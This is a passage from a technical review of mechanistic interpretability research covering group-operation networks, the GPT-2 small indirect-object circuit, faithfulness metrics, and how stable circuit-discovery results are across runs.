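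Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory. In mathematics, a representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining permutations. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and gives each answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right),$$

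where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which is what the product becomes when $c$ is right. In modular addition, $\rho(a)$ is a rotation by the angle $\omega a$, and the trace is $2\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, twice the clock's score.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. One is the sign, which records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The other is the standard representation, a set of 4-by-4 matrices. Replacing the scores with an approximation built from these two representations reduced the test loss by 70%. Networks trained from other starting weights used other representations, so the researchers argued that such networks use circuits from the same family but not necessarily the same circuit.

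Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the experiment and found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign. Over 99% of neurons responded similarly to permutations in the same coset. A typical coset is the set of 24 permutations that move item 1 to place 5.

Suppose a neuron gives places 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the value of the place where the first permutation puts item 1, and subtracts the value of the place from which the second permutation fills place 5. If both are place 2, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, and the combined permutation moves item 1 to place 5. If they are places 2 and 4, the total is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the combined permutation moves item 1 elsewhere. A ReLU unit detects only positive totals, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect the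 negative ones. Repeating this for all 25 combinations of item and place identifies the combined permutation.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the networks' scores. In the standard representation, the trace of a permutation's matrix is the number of items the permutation leaves in place, minus one. In the matrix account, an answer's score is therefore the number of items that it and the right answer send to the same place, minus one. The right answer has five matches, and an answer one swap away has three. A network that counts shared cosets would rank the answers in the same order.

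Stander and colleagues used interventions to look for differences between the coset and matrix accounts. Across 128 networks, reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution to the hidden layer reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which responds to both positive and negative totals, reduced the average loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. Only the coset account predicts this improvement. Output weights had an average correlation of 81% among neurons that detect the same coset, but were uncorrelated among neurons for different cosets of the same type, even though these neurons often used the same representation.

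The successful interventions gave the coset account only limited support. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network that the account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction. A failed intervention could still have refuted the account.

### Proofs as tests of explanations

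Wu and colleagues found structure that explains both sets of observations. The 4-by-4 matrices of the standard representation rearrange five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Part of a neuron's input is the position of one of these points along a fixed direction after a permutation has moved it. The point can land in only five places, so this part takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. It also comes from a single representation. Wu and colleagues prove that any input weights with both properties must have this form.

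In their account, a complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points. The standard representation has five points, so it needs 25 neurons. Another representation uses matrices of the same size but needs at least ten points, and therefore at least 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn it less often, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed but matrix size could not explain.

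To check the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a computer-generated proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. The program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates, for each pair of inputs, how far the right answer leads every other answer. It then works out how much smaller the lead could be in the real network. If the ideal lead for a pair is 10, and the real one can be at most 4 smaller, the real network must answer that pair correctly. The proven accuracy is the share of pairs for which this argument works.

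Trying all 14,400 pairs always proves the exact accuracy, without any understanding of the network. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% needs no calculation. To prove a high accuracy with less work than trying every pair, the program has to use regularities that the weights really have. Here, the ideal network has the same lead for every pair, so one run is enough to check it. If the explanation is wrong, the ideal network will be far from the real one and the proven accuracy will be low, though still a valid lower bound. A tighter bound from a shorter proof therefore counts as evidence for an explanation.

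Across 100 trained networks, checking every pair of inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and gave a mean accuracy of 100%. A proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and gave a mean lower bound on accuracy of 50.4%. The bound was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. Wu and colleagues found departures from their account, such as missing pairs of points, in 45 networks. The mean bound for the other 55 was 91.7%.

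The coset account gave a bound of 0% for every network, even though all 100 networks had the cosets. The account leaves many details of the weights open, and the program had to use the worst case for each one. Its assumptions may also have been more pessimistic than necessary. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, though a high bound is strong evidence for it. Even a high bound does not show that the explanation is unique, since a different one might support an equally good proof.

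The proofs do not explain why training produces these neurons. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question for every finite group, which covers both modular addition and permutations. It proves that, under an approximation that holds while the network's scores are small, training almost always drives each neuron to a single representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs). The neuron also keeps only a rank-one part of that representation's matrices, so it depends on them only along one pair of directions. The weights that Wu and colleagues found also have this form, but the theorem does not imply that the directions pick out cosets, and it covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU.

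McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group. They tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations. The failed coset proofs suggest that a coset description would need more detail to account for a network's accuracy.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In all of these disputes, someone had to propose an algorithm before anyone could test it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to decide whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

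The congruity method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour, then compares the networks' hidden activations. The distance between two networks depends on how well a linear map can turn one's activations into the other's. If two networks share an interpretation, a variant of one should be closer to its own original than to the other network only about half the time. The congruity score is 1 in that case and 0 if each variant is always closer to its own original.

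Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

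They then compared language models on a task of naming the person who receives something. Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agreed with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. In another test, they compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word with how it identifies parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all words and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, where grammar matters more.

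Their theorems give limits on the distance $D$ between two interpretations. If $d$ is the distance between the networks' activations, then

$$\frac{d - s}{L + 1} \;\leq\; D \;\leq\; d + s + 2\omega + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2.$$

Here $s$ allows for differences between the networks' outputs and for activations that are not quite linearly related to those outputs. $L$ limits how much a small change in a circuit can alter the activations, and $\omega$ (no longer a frequency) is the error in recovering the circuit's relevant features from the activations. $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ. The theorems assume that all these quantities are finite and that at least one suitable network implements the second interpretation on the first network's architecture.

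Very different activations therefore imply different interpretations if $s$ and $L$ are small. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are also small. An abstract template such as approximate cosets has many implementations, which makes $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ large and the upper limit uninformative.

To use the method, researchers also need to know which parts of a network they can alter safely. Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia using circuits that other researchers had found. For the parts-of-speech test, they found the circuit themselves with an existing method. A mistake in any of these circuits could affect the comparison. Researchers testing the clock and pizza networks would face a further choice, because the two networks have nearly identical activations at the disc but different scores.

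## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia on the task of naming the person who receives something. The task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which explains how GPT-2 small performs it with a circuit of 26 attention heads. The task became a standard test for new circuit-finding methods. In 2026 another group reported that GPT-2 small contains many subgraphs that can do the task, some with almost no edges in common.

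### The 2022 circuit

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which here is the logit (raw score) the model gives to "Mary" minus the one it gives to "John". The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

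A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. In the proposed circuit, three main types of head carry out this procedure. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this signal to the end of the prompt, where it reduces the name mover heads' attention to John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second way to detect the repetition. Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, which may keep the model from being overconfident.

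To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, patching in activations from prompts with three unrelated names and letting the change spread only along chosen paths. They also checked what the heads do by passing names through the weights of a name mover. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

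They then tested the whole circuit by replacing the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts with three unrelated names. These averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but not which name occurs twice. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance. A smaller circuit, without the negative heads and some others, came at least as close to the full model, so faithfulness alone was not enough to choose between the two circuits.

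Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete or was missing parts. If a model has two identical circuits and needs only one, either is faithful, but the model can still do the task when that one is removed. They therefore removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The results stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of heads. But when they used an algorithm to search for the sets that produced the largest gap, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing something.

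The account did correctly predict that, if the model relies on repetition, repeating Mary's name would cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model gave John a higher probability than Mary from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the share was 0.4%.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the seventh type of head when they removed all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight with the largest effect backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them had behaved much like name movers, while the others had attended either equally to both names or mostly to John.

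*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this takeover to the weights. The output of the name movers normally keeps the backup heads from attending to Mary, so the backup heads attend to her once the name movers are removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of self-repair with a small model that adds the outputs of two components, $x$ and $f$. Normally $x$ supplies the whole signal and $f$ contributes nothing. If we set $x$ to zero, $f$ supplies the missing signal and the output stays the same. Removing $x$ alone would therefore suggest that $x$ is irrelevant, even though the output normally depends entirely on it.

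### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% figure depends on how the test is run. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the scores rose substantially. When they ablated edges at specific positions, the test closest to the proposed circuit, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored Mary more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, or when they patched in activations from single prompts instead of averages.

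The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers 3/4.5, or 67%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get 50% and 200%, or 125% overall. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave the lower score on their data too. A circuit can also match the model on average without matching it on many of the prompts. The middle half of the individual percentages covered a range of up to 50 points.

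Miller and colleagues also explained why ACDC had recovered the known circuits of two tiny compiled transformers only when it set edges to zero. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of x's among the characters so far, and it has an edge that carries only token positions. Positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching this edge changes nothing, whereas setting it to zero destroys information that the program uses. The edge therefore belongs in the correct circuit only for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for each type of ablation as the reference, ACDC and two other methods recovered both transformers' circuits perfectly.

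The choice of ablation therefore partly determines the task. When the rest of the network is set to zero, the circuit must predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. When the rest is set to its averages from similar sentences, it still supplies the information that a name comes next. This also affects the use of Wang and colleagues' circuit as an answer key for automated methods. Conmy and colleagues had already thought the circuit likely to contain unnecessary edges and lack important ones.

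### Two sheaves with 96 edges in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, set everything outside the subgraph to zero. They call the subgraph a sheaf if it can then do the task and also contributes causally to the behaviour in the full model. Their search method, DiscoGP, keeps the network's weights fixed and gives each edge $e$ an adjustable number $l_e$. A higher number makes the edge more likely to stay. Gradient descent adjusts all these numbers together.

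After finding one sheaf, with edges $R$, they searched for another with a penalty on using the same edges again. The search minimises a loss with four weighted terms. The first penalises wrong answers and the second penalises large subgraphs. The third, the completeness term, penalises a subgraph if the rest of the network can still do the task without it. The last is the penalty on reuse,

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

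where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma$ turns $l_e$ into a number between 0 and 1. Each edge that the new sheaf is likely to reuse therefore adds to the loss.

The search produced two sheaves for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges out of about 32,500. Both ranked the correct name higher on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges found in either, an overlap of 4.1%. When Chen and colleagues removed one of the sheaves from the network, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between two names.

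Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance, but two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, and the sheaves shared twice as many. Without the penalty, two searches from different starting points had an overlap of 18.5%, more than ten times the chance level. The search therefore selects some edges more often than others, but it can avoid most of them when the penalty is applied.

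The two sheaves overlap more in their components than in their edges, at 64%. But each uses about 70% of all components, and random selections that large would overlap by 54%. Shared components can also be a poor sign of a shared task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five newer models and found an average overlap of 0.56 between the components that EAP-IG selected for different tasks. The overlap was only 0.23 between the components that EAP-IG and another method selected for the same task.

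Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one sheaf, only 11 appeared in all 20, which they take as evidence that the sheaves have no meaningful common core. However, requiring an edge to appear every time is a severe test: if each search had an 80% chance of including a useful edge, only about 1% of the useful edges would appear in all 20 sheaves. Random selections of the same size would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as the sheaves did. The searches seem to draw on a limited pool of edges but select different subsets of it.

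### Other tasks and methods

Chen and colleagues found pairs of sheaves with little overlap for other tasks too. Several of these tasks came from BLiMP, a collection of grammatical tests, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". On these tests, the sheaves' accuracy ranged from 91% to 100% and their overlap from 5% to 8%. Two sheaves for completing Python documentation, with 99% and 100% accuracy, overlapped by 11%. In Pythia-160M, 20 sheaves for indirect objects shared 39 of 11,470 edges, though their accuracy averaged only about 80%.

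The choice of circuit was also unstable with other methods. ACDC visits the heads in a layer in numerical order, but the numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues shuffled the order across runs. When they patched in corrupted activations, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy, and 174 of the 608 edges found in any run appeared in every run. When they patched in zeros instead, 302 of 6,951 edges appeared in every run. The circuits found with corrupted activations are thus much more alike than the sheaves, with about half of an average circuit appearing in every run.

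Edge attribution patching produced different circuits when only the names in the prompts changed, such as from John and Mary to Alice and Bob. This is weaker evidence for rival explanations, because many of the circuits performed the task poorly. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, even a new batch of the same kind of prompts can change the circuit.

### A chain of three edges

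Chen and colleagues next looked for the smallest subgraph that could still do the task. The edges that all their sheaves had in common were enough for over 90% accuracy, even when only 11 remained. By trying smaller and smaller subsets of these, they found a chain of three edges that reached 86.7% by itself:

$$\text{input} \to \text{first MLP} \to \text{head 10.7} \to \text{output}.$$

Head 10.7 is head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero. The chain supplies only the head's values (the information it copies), not the signals that determine where it attends.

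These three edges look like a core. They were among the edges common to all the sheaves, despite the penalty on reuse. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the existing sheaves, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They also prohibited the three edges and searched again, which is the circuit equivalent of fixing a parameter and refitting the others. They found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy.

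They then divided the prompts into two groups, one where the answer is always the first name ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to") and one where it is always the second ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). For each group, the search found small, accurate sheaves without any of the three edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly reports that different templates tend to activate different circuits. But dividing the prompts also makes the task easier, because a subgraph that always outputs the first name would be perfect on one group without detecting which name occurs twice. These sheaves would be stronger evidence against a core if each also worked on the other group.

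In another test, Chen and colleagues removed the three edges from the full model and left everything else in place:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8 to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3 to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper concludes that none of the edges is indispensable. The table supports this for single edges in the full model, but it does not support the broader claim that the model has no essential components, because removing any two of the three edges makes it fail. The paper also applies the result to the three-edge sheaf, but the edges there form a single chain, so cutting any one would disconnect the input from the output.

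Accuracy may also fail to show the effect of removing one edge. Suppose the logit for Mary is 1 point higher than the logit for the other name, and each of two edges contributes 0.6 to that difference. Removing one edge leaves a difference of 0.4, so the answer is still right, but removing both leaves −0.2 and makes it wrong. Each edge would then appear dispensable even though it supplies more than half of the difference. The logit differences after each removal would show whether this happened.

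Removing both the edge into head 10.7 and the edge from that head to the output reduced accuracy in the table from 99.8% to 31.6%. This remains puzzling because, once the edge to the output is gone, the edge into the head can matter only through the few components above the head. The accuracy is also well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the damaged model usually chose John. It would be useful for another group to repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on this result.

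### Does the model use these subgraphs?

Head 10.7 is also in Wang and colleagues' circuit, as one of the two negative name movers. In the full model, it attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. The test's use of zeros may explain how a subgraph could still produce the right answer through this head.

In the three-edge chain, head 10.7 receives nothing that would make it attend to one word more than another, so it should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. John occurs twice and Mary once. A head that lowers the score of every name it attends to will therefore lower John's score more than Mary's, and the chain will predict Mary. This explanation is an inference from the two papers, but one could test it by repeating Mary's name until it occurs more often than John's. The chain should then predict John.

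If this is right, the chain uses real weights to do something that the intact model does not do. Searches that optimise a mask over the edges generally run this risk. DiscoGP searches for a set of edges that gives the answer after tens of thousands of others have been set to zero, not for the edges that carry the answer in normal use, and there are a great many possible sets. Good performance in isolation shows that the network's parts can be combined to do the task, but not that the network combines them in this way.

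The two large sheaves are also unlikely to be independent mechanisms. Removing the first from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges, but accuracy falls to 46%. In Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel circuits, the second would have kept working after the first was removed. Here, either the 96 shared edges are essential to both sheaves, or the second works only when the rest of the network is switched off. The completeness term in the search's loss also directly rewards the drop in accuracy when a sheaf is removed.

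Chen and colleagues distinguish their sheaves, which they consider all active during normal operation, from backup heads, which take over only after damage. The distinction is valid, since a network could have several mechanisms working in parallel without any of them being a backup. But testing a sheaf in isolation cannot show that it is active during normal operation, because the test sets about 96% of the edges to zero, which is itself severe damage. A sheaf that leaves out the connections from the name movers to the backup heads also removes what normally suppresses the backup heads, so it could rely on behaviour that those heads never show in the intact model. Researchers could check this by comparing the activations inside each sheaf with those of the same components in the full model.

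### Why different sums can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that each edge $e$ in a circuit $C$ adds its own contribution $J_e$ to the model's answer scores, so that

$$z_C \approx z_0 + \sum_{e \in C} J_e,$$

where $z_0$ is the same for every circuit. Two circuits then give nearly the same answers if their contributions have nearly the same sum. Contributions of 3 and 5 add up to 8, for instance, and so do 2 and 6.

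Such coincidences are inevitable if there are enough circuits. If each of 40 edges adds between 0 and 1 to the preference for Mary, the sum for any circuit with exactly 20 of them lies between 0 and 20. There are about 138 billion such circuits, so if we divide this range into 20,000 intervals of width 0.001, an average interval contains nearly seven million circuits. Chen and colleagues prove that if the intervals are crowded enough, some pair of circuits in the same interval must also have low overlap.

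The sums do not have to match exactly, because the model only has to choose the right name. If its score for Mary is 2 points above its score for John, each score can change by up to 1 point before the answer changes. More generally, the answer stays the same as long as every score changes by less than half the margin.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It treats the contributions as fixed and additive. This approximation holds close to the full model, but the sheaves leave out about 97% of the edges. The counting argument also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and the proof assumes that both resemble the full model.

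The guarantee weakens quickly as the circuits have to match more outputs. In the example with 40 edges, a second prompt raises the number of cells from 20,000 to 400 million, which leaves an average of about 345 circuits per cell. A third prompt raises it to eight trillion, which is more than the number of circuits, so two circuits no longer have to share a cell. GPT-2 small has far more edges, and there are about $10^{1{,}900}$ ways to choose 1,000 of them. Even with a coarse grid of ten intervals per score, the guarantee ends at around 1,900 scores. This might cover a large set of two-choice questions, but GPT-2 scores about 50,000 possible next tokens after a single prompt. Different circuits might still agree on all of these scores, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

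### Matching more of the output

The main results use a very lenient measure of success. A sheaf passes on a prompt if it scores Mary above John, even if it scores some unrelated word higher than both. GPT-2 small itself gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other continuations. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, compared with Wang and colleagues' 99.3%, presumably because it required the correct name to outscore every other token, including the other name.

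Chen and colleagues tried a more demanding target with another method that optimises a mask. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced this method, which normally looks for a circuit that matches the full model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. Chen and colleagues ran it several times in this form, and several times with a loss that considered only the task answer:

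| Task | What the circuit has to match | Average edges | Accuracy | Lowest overlap between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Task answer | 320 | 98.65% | 0.064 |
| Indirect object | All next-token probabilities | 499 | 96.95% | 0.340 |
| Python documentation | Task answer | 1,749 | 99.75% | 0.109 |
| Python documentation | All next-token probabilities | 3,428 | 88.25% | 0.344 |

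On indirect object identification, the more demanding target raised the number of edges shared by all runs from 35 to 226. Larger circuits overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the difference. Random circuits of 499 edges would overlap by less than 0.01, and random circuits of 3,428 edges by about 0.05.

Many edge sets can reproduce a single comparison between two names. Matching the other output probabilities as well rules out some of the sets that differ elsewhere in the output. Adding informative experiments constrains a biological model similarly. Many settings of the PC12 model's rates can reproduce a few curves, but five complementary experiments together determined the rates.

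Chen and colleagues instead think that matching every probability forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task, which makes the circuits look more stable than they are. This is probably part of the explanation, since a circuit needs some edges just to give sensible probabilities to words like "the" and "her". To find out how large a part, one could run the same search on unrelated sentences, discard the edges that appear there too, and compare the remaining edges. If these still overlapped more than they do with the simpler target, the extra outputs would be helping to identify how the model chooses the name. Even with the more demanding target, the two least similar circuits for indirect objects shared only about a third of their edges.

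## Extracting the same circuit again: GPT-2, Llama and Pythia

Chen and colleagues designed their search to avoid edges it had already used. Most researchers instead run one search on one set of prompts and publish the circuit it returns. Two studies from 2026 repeated this usual kind of search many times. One measured how much the circuits changed between runs, and the other tested whether the changes affected what the circuits do.

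### Edge effects from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, begin with the effect of one edge on one prompt. They patch the edge on a clean prompt $x$ with its value from a corrupted prompt $x'$, and record the change in the output measure $Y$:

$$S_e(x, x') = Y_{\text{patched}}(x, x') - Y_{\text{clean}}(x).$$

Most circuit searches look for the edges with the largest average effects over all prompts of a given kind. Researchers cannot run every such prompt, so they average over a sample and apply a cutoff.

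Méloux and colleagues used exact patching to calculate the effects of edges in GPT-2 small on two tasks, naming the indirect object and completing a year. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they used edge attribution patching to estimate the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Exact patching has no approximation error, so the variation it found reflects real differences between prompts. The gradient estimates add noise to that variation.

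An average can still be fairly accurate when single prompts disagree. With 100 prompts, its standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation across prompts. That is 5% of the mean for an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean, and 20% for one whose standard deviation is twice its mean. But for an edge near the cutoff, a small error decides whether it stays in the circuit. Suppose 40 edges are always included and another 40 are so close to the cutoff that each is included half the time. About two thirds of each circuit will then be the same in every run, and two runs will share about 50 of the 70 edges found in either, an overlap of 0.71.

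### Resampling the prompts

To measure how much a circuit depends on the sample, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate how much a result would vary if one collected the data again. They drew prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set was as large as the original. Some prompts appear several times in the new set, and when the set is large, about 37% do not appear at all.

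For example, suppose an edge has effects of 4, 1, 3, 0 and 2 on five prompts, and the cutoff is an average of 1.5. The average is 2, so the edge stays in the circuit. It also stays if a resample contains the effects 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, which average 3. But another resample might contain 0, 1, 1, 2 and 0, which average 0.8, and the edge would be dropped.

The researchers made 100 resamples for each combination of model and task, repeated the whole search on each, and averaged the overlap over all pairs of circuits. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of that Llama model trained to follow instructions. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets of the same general kind. Circuit error is again the share of inputs on which the circuit and the model disagree.

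| Source of the new prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than resampling them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism survives changes in wording while the particular edges fluctuate with the sample. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrasing average leaves out subject–verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows include, the average overlaps are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, so the gap is even wider.

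For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the more stable circuits also matched the model much more closely. The average error was 0.16 for these circuits, which came from paraphrasing, and 0.66 for those from bootstrap resampling. Wording alone may therefore not explain the difference in stability.

### Very small circuits with high error

Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the method on the instruction-trained Llama model and compared each circuit with a median circuit for the task. The lowest overlap was 0.086 for completing years and 0.071 for identifying indirect objects.

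These figures come from tiny circuits. The first compares circuits of 28 and 10 edges that share three, and the second compares circuits of six and nine edges that share one. The year circuits disagreed with the model's output on about 20% of prompts, the indirect-object circuits on about 69%, and the subject–verb circuits in both Llama models on 69% to 80%. If a circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour, its instability shows that the search is unreliable at that size, but is weak evidence about circuits that do reproduce it.

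Differences in size can also make overlap misleading. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, one version returned a circuit of 448 edges, which had an overlap of 0.016 with the median circuit of seven edges. The overlap is this low even though the larger circuit contains all seven edges (7/448 ≈ 0.016). The larger circuit still had an error of 0.59.

GPT-2 small provides better evidence of instability in a reasonably accurate circuit. On the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits had an average error of 0.11 and an average overlap of 0.67. On the year task, the researchers varied the data and settings together and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and about half of those 464 appeared in at least 10%. The most frequent edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. Chen and colleagues' sheaves showed a similar pattern.

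The amplitude of the noise used to corrupt prompts also changes what the search tests. The researchers added random noise to the embeddings and found that overlap varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Weak noise tests which components respond to a slight disturbance, while strong noise tests which ones respond when most of the information is gone, so the two resulting circuits could differ without either being wrong.

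### Sampling noise and non-identifiability

More prompts would remove some of this instability. If an edge's true average is slightly above the cutoff, a large enough sample will show it. But even unlimited prompts would not remove non-identifiability, in which several circuits satisfy the same criteria equally well. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so sampling noise cannot explain its 85 perfect circuits. This distinction resembles the one between practical and structural identifiability in biological models. More prompts also will not correct the systematic error that gradient methods introduce by treating the network as linear.

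Méloux and colleagues say that their results are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps between pairs sometimes clustered around several values. This would happen if the search were switching between a few distinct circuits, but a handful of borderline edges could also produce it.

A stable result would not prove that a circuit is unique either. With unlimited prompts, a method that keeps the edges with the highest average scores will return the same circuit every time, even if many others would be just as faithful. The bootstrap measures how consistent one method is, so finding other faithful circuits requires a different test, such as excluding the first circuit's edges and searching again.

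Other experiments suggest that much of the noise is avoidable. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compared circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts each and found that a method called CEAP produced more stable circuits than EAP-IG, with comparable faithfulness. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that handle the difference between animate and inanimate things, repeated its search three times with different random seeds and examples. The circuits had an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 and were equally faithful.

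The result that researchers care about may change little even when a circuit's edges change. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Circuits from two different samples of examples overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 respectively (1 means the same direction). They were this similar because each vector averages over many features and depends little on any one edge.

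### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues tested whether a language model uses different circuits for common and rare words. They chose a task whose rule is the same for both. The model reads five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture that follows word frequency in the training data. They used only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands.

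They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, three times in each of these five conditions and with fresh words each time, which produced 75 circuits. In the four models above 70 million parameters, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Removing a circuit from any of the five models reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%. These circuits are therefore much better candidate explanations than most of the Llama circuits above.

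| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted for common words and one extracted for rare words share little more than a third of their edges, but two circuits for the same frequency band overlap hardly any more. The low overlap between bands therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has two mechanisms. The differences between bands are statistically reliable but small, and the circuits do nearly as well on other bands as on their own.

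Overlap is generally lower in the larger models, partly because their circuits use a smaller share of the edges. The circuits average 30.9% of all edges in the smallest model and 2.8% in the largest, so random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.18 and 0.014 respectively. Relative to chance, the largest model's circuits are more consistent than the smallest model's.

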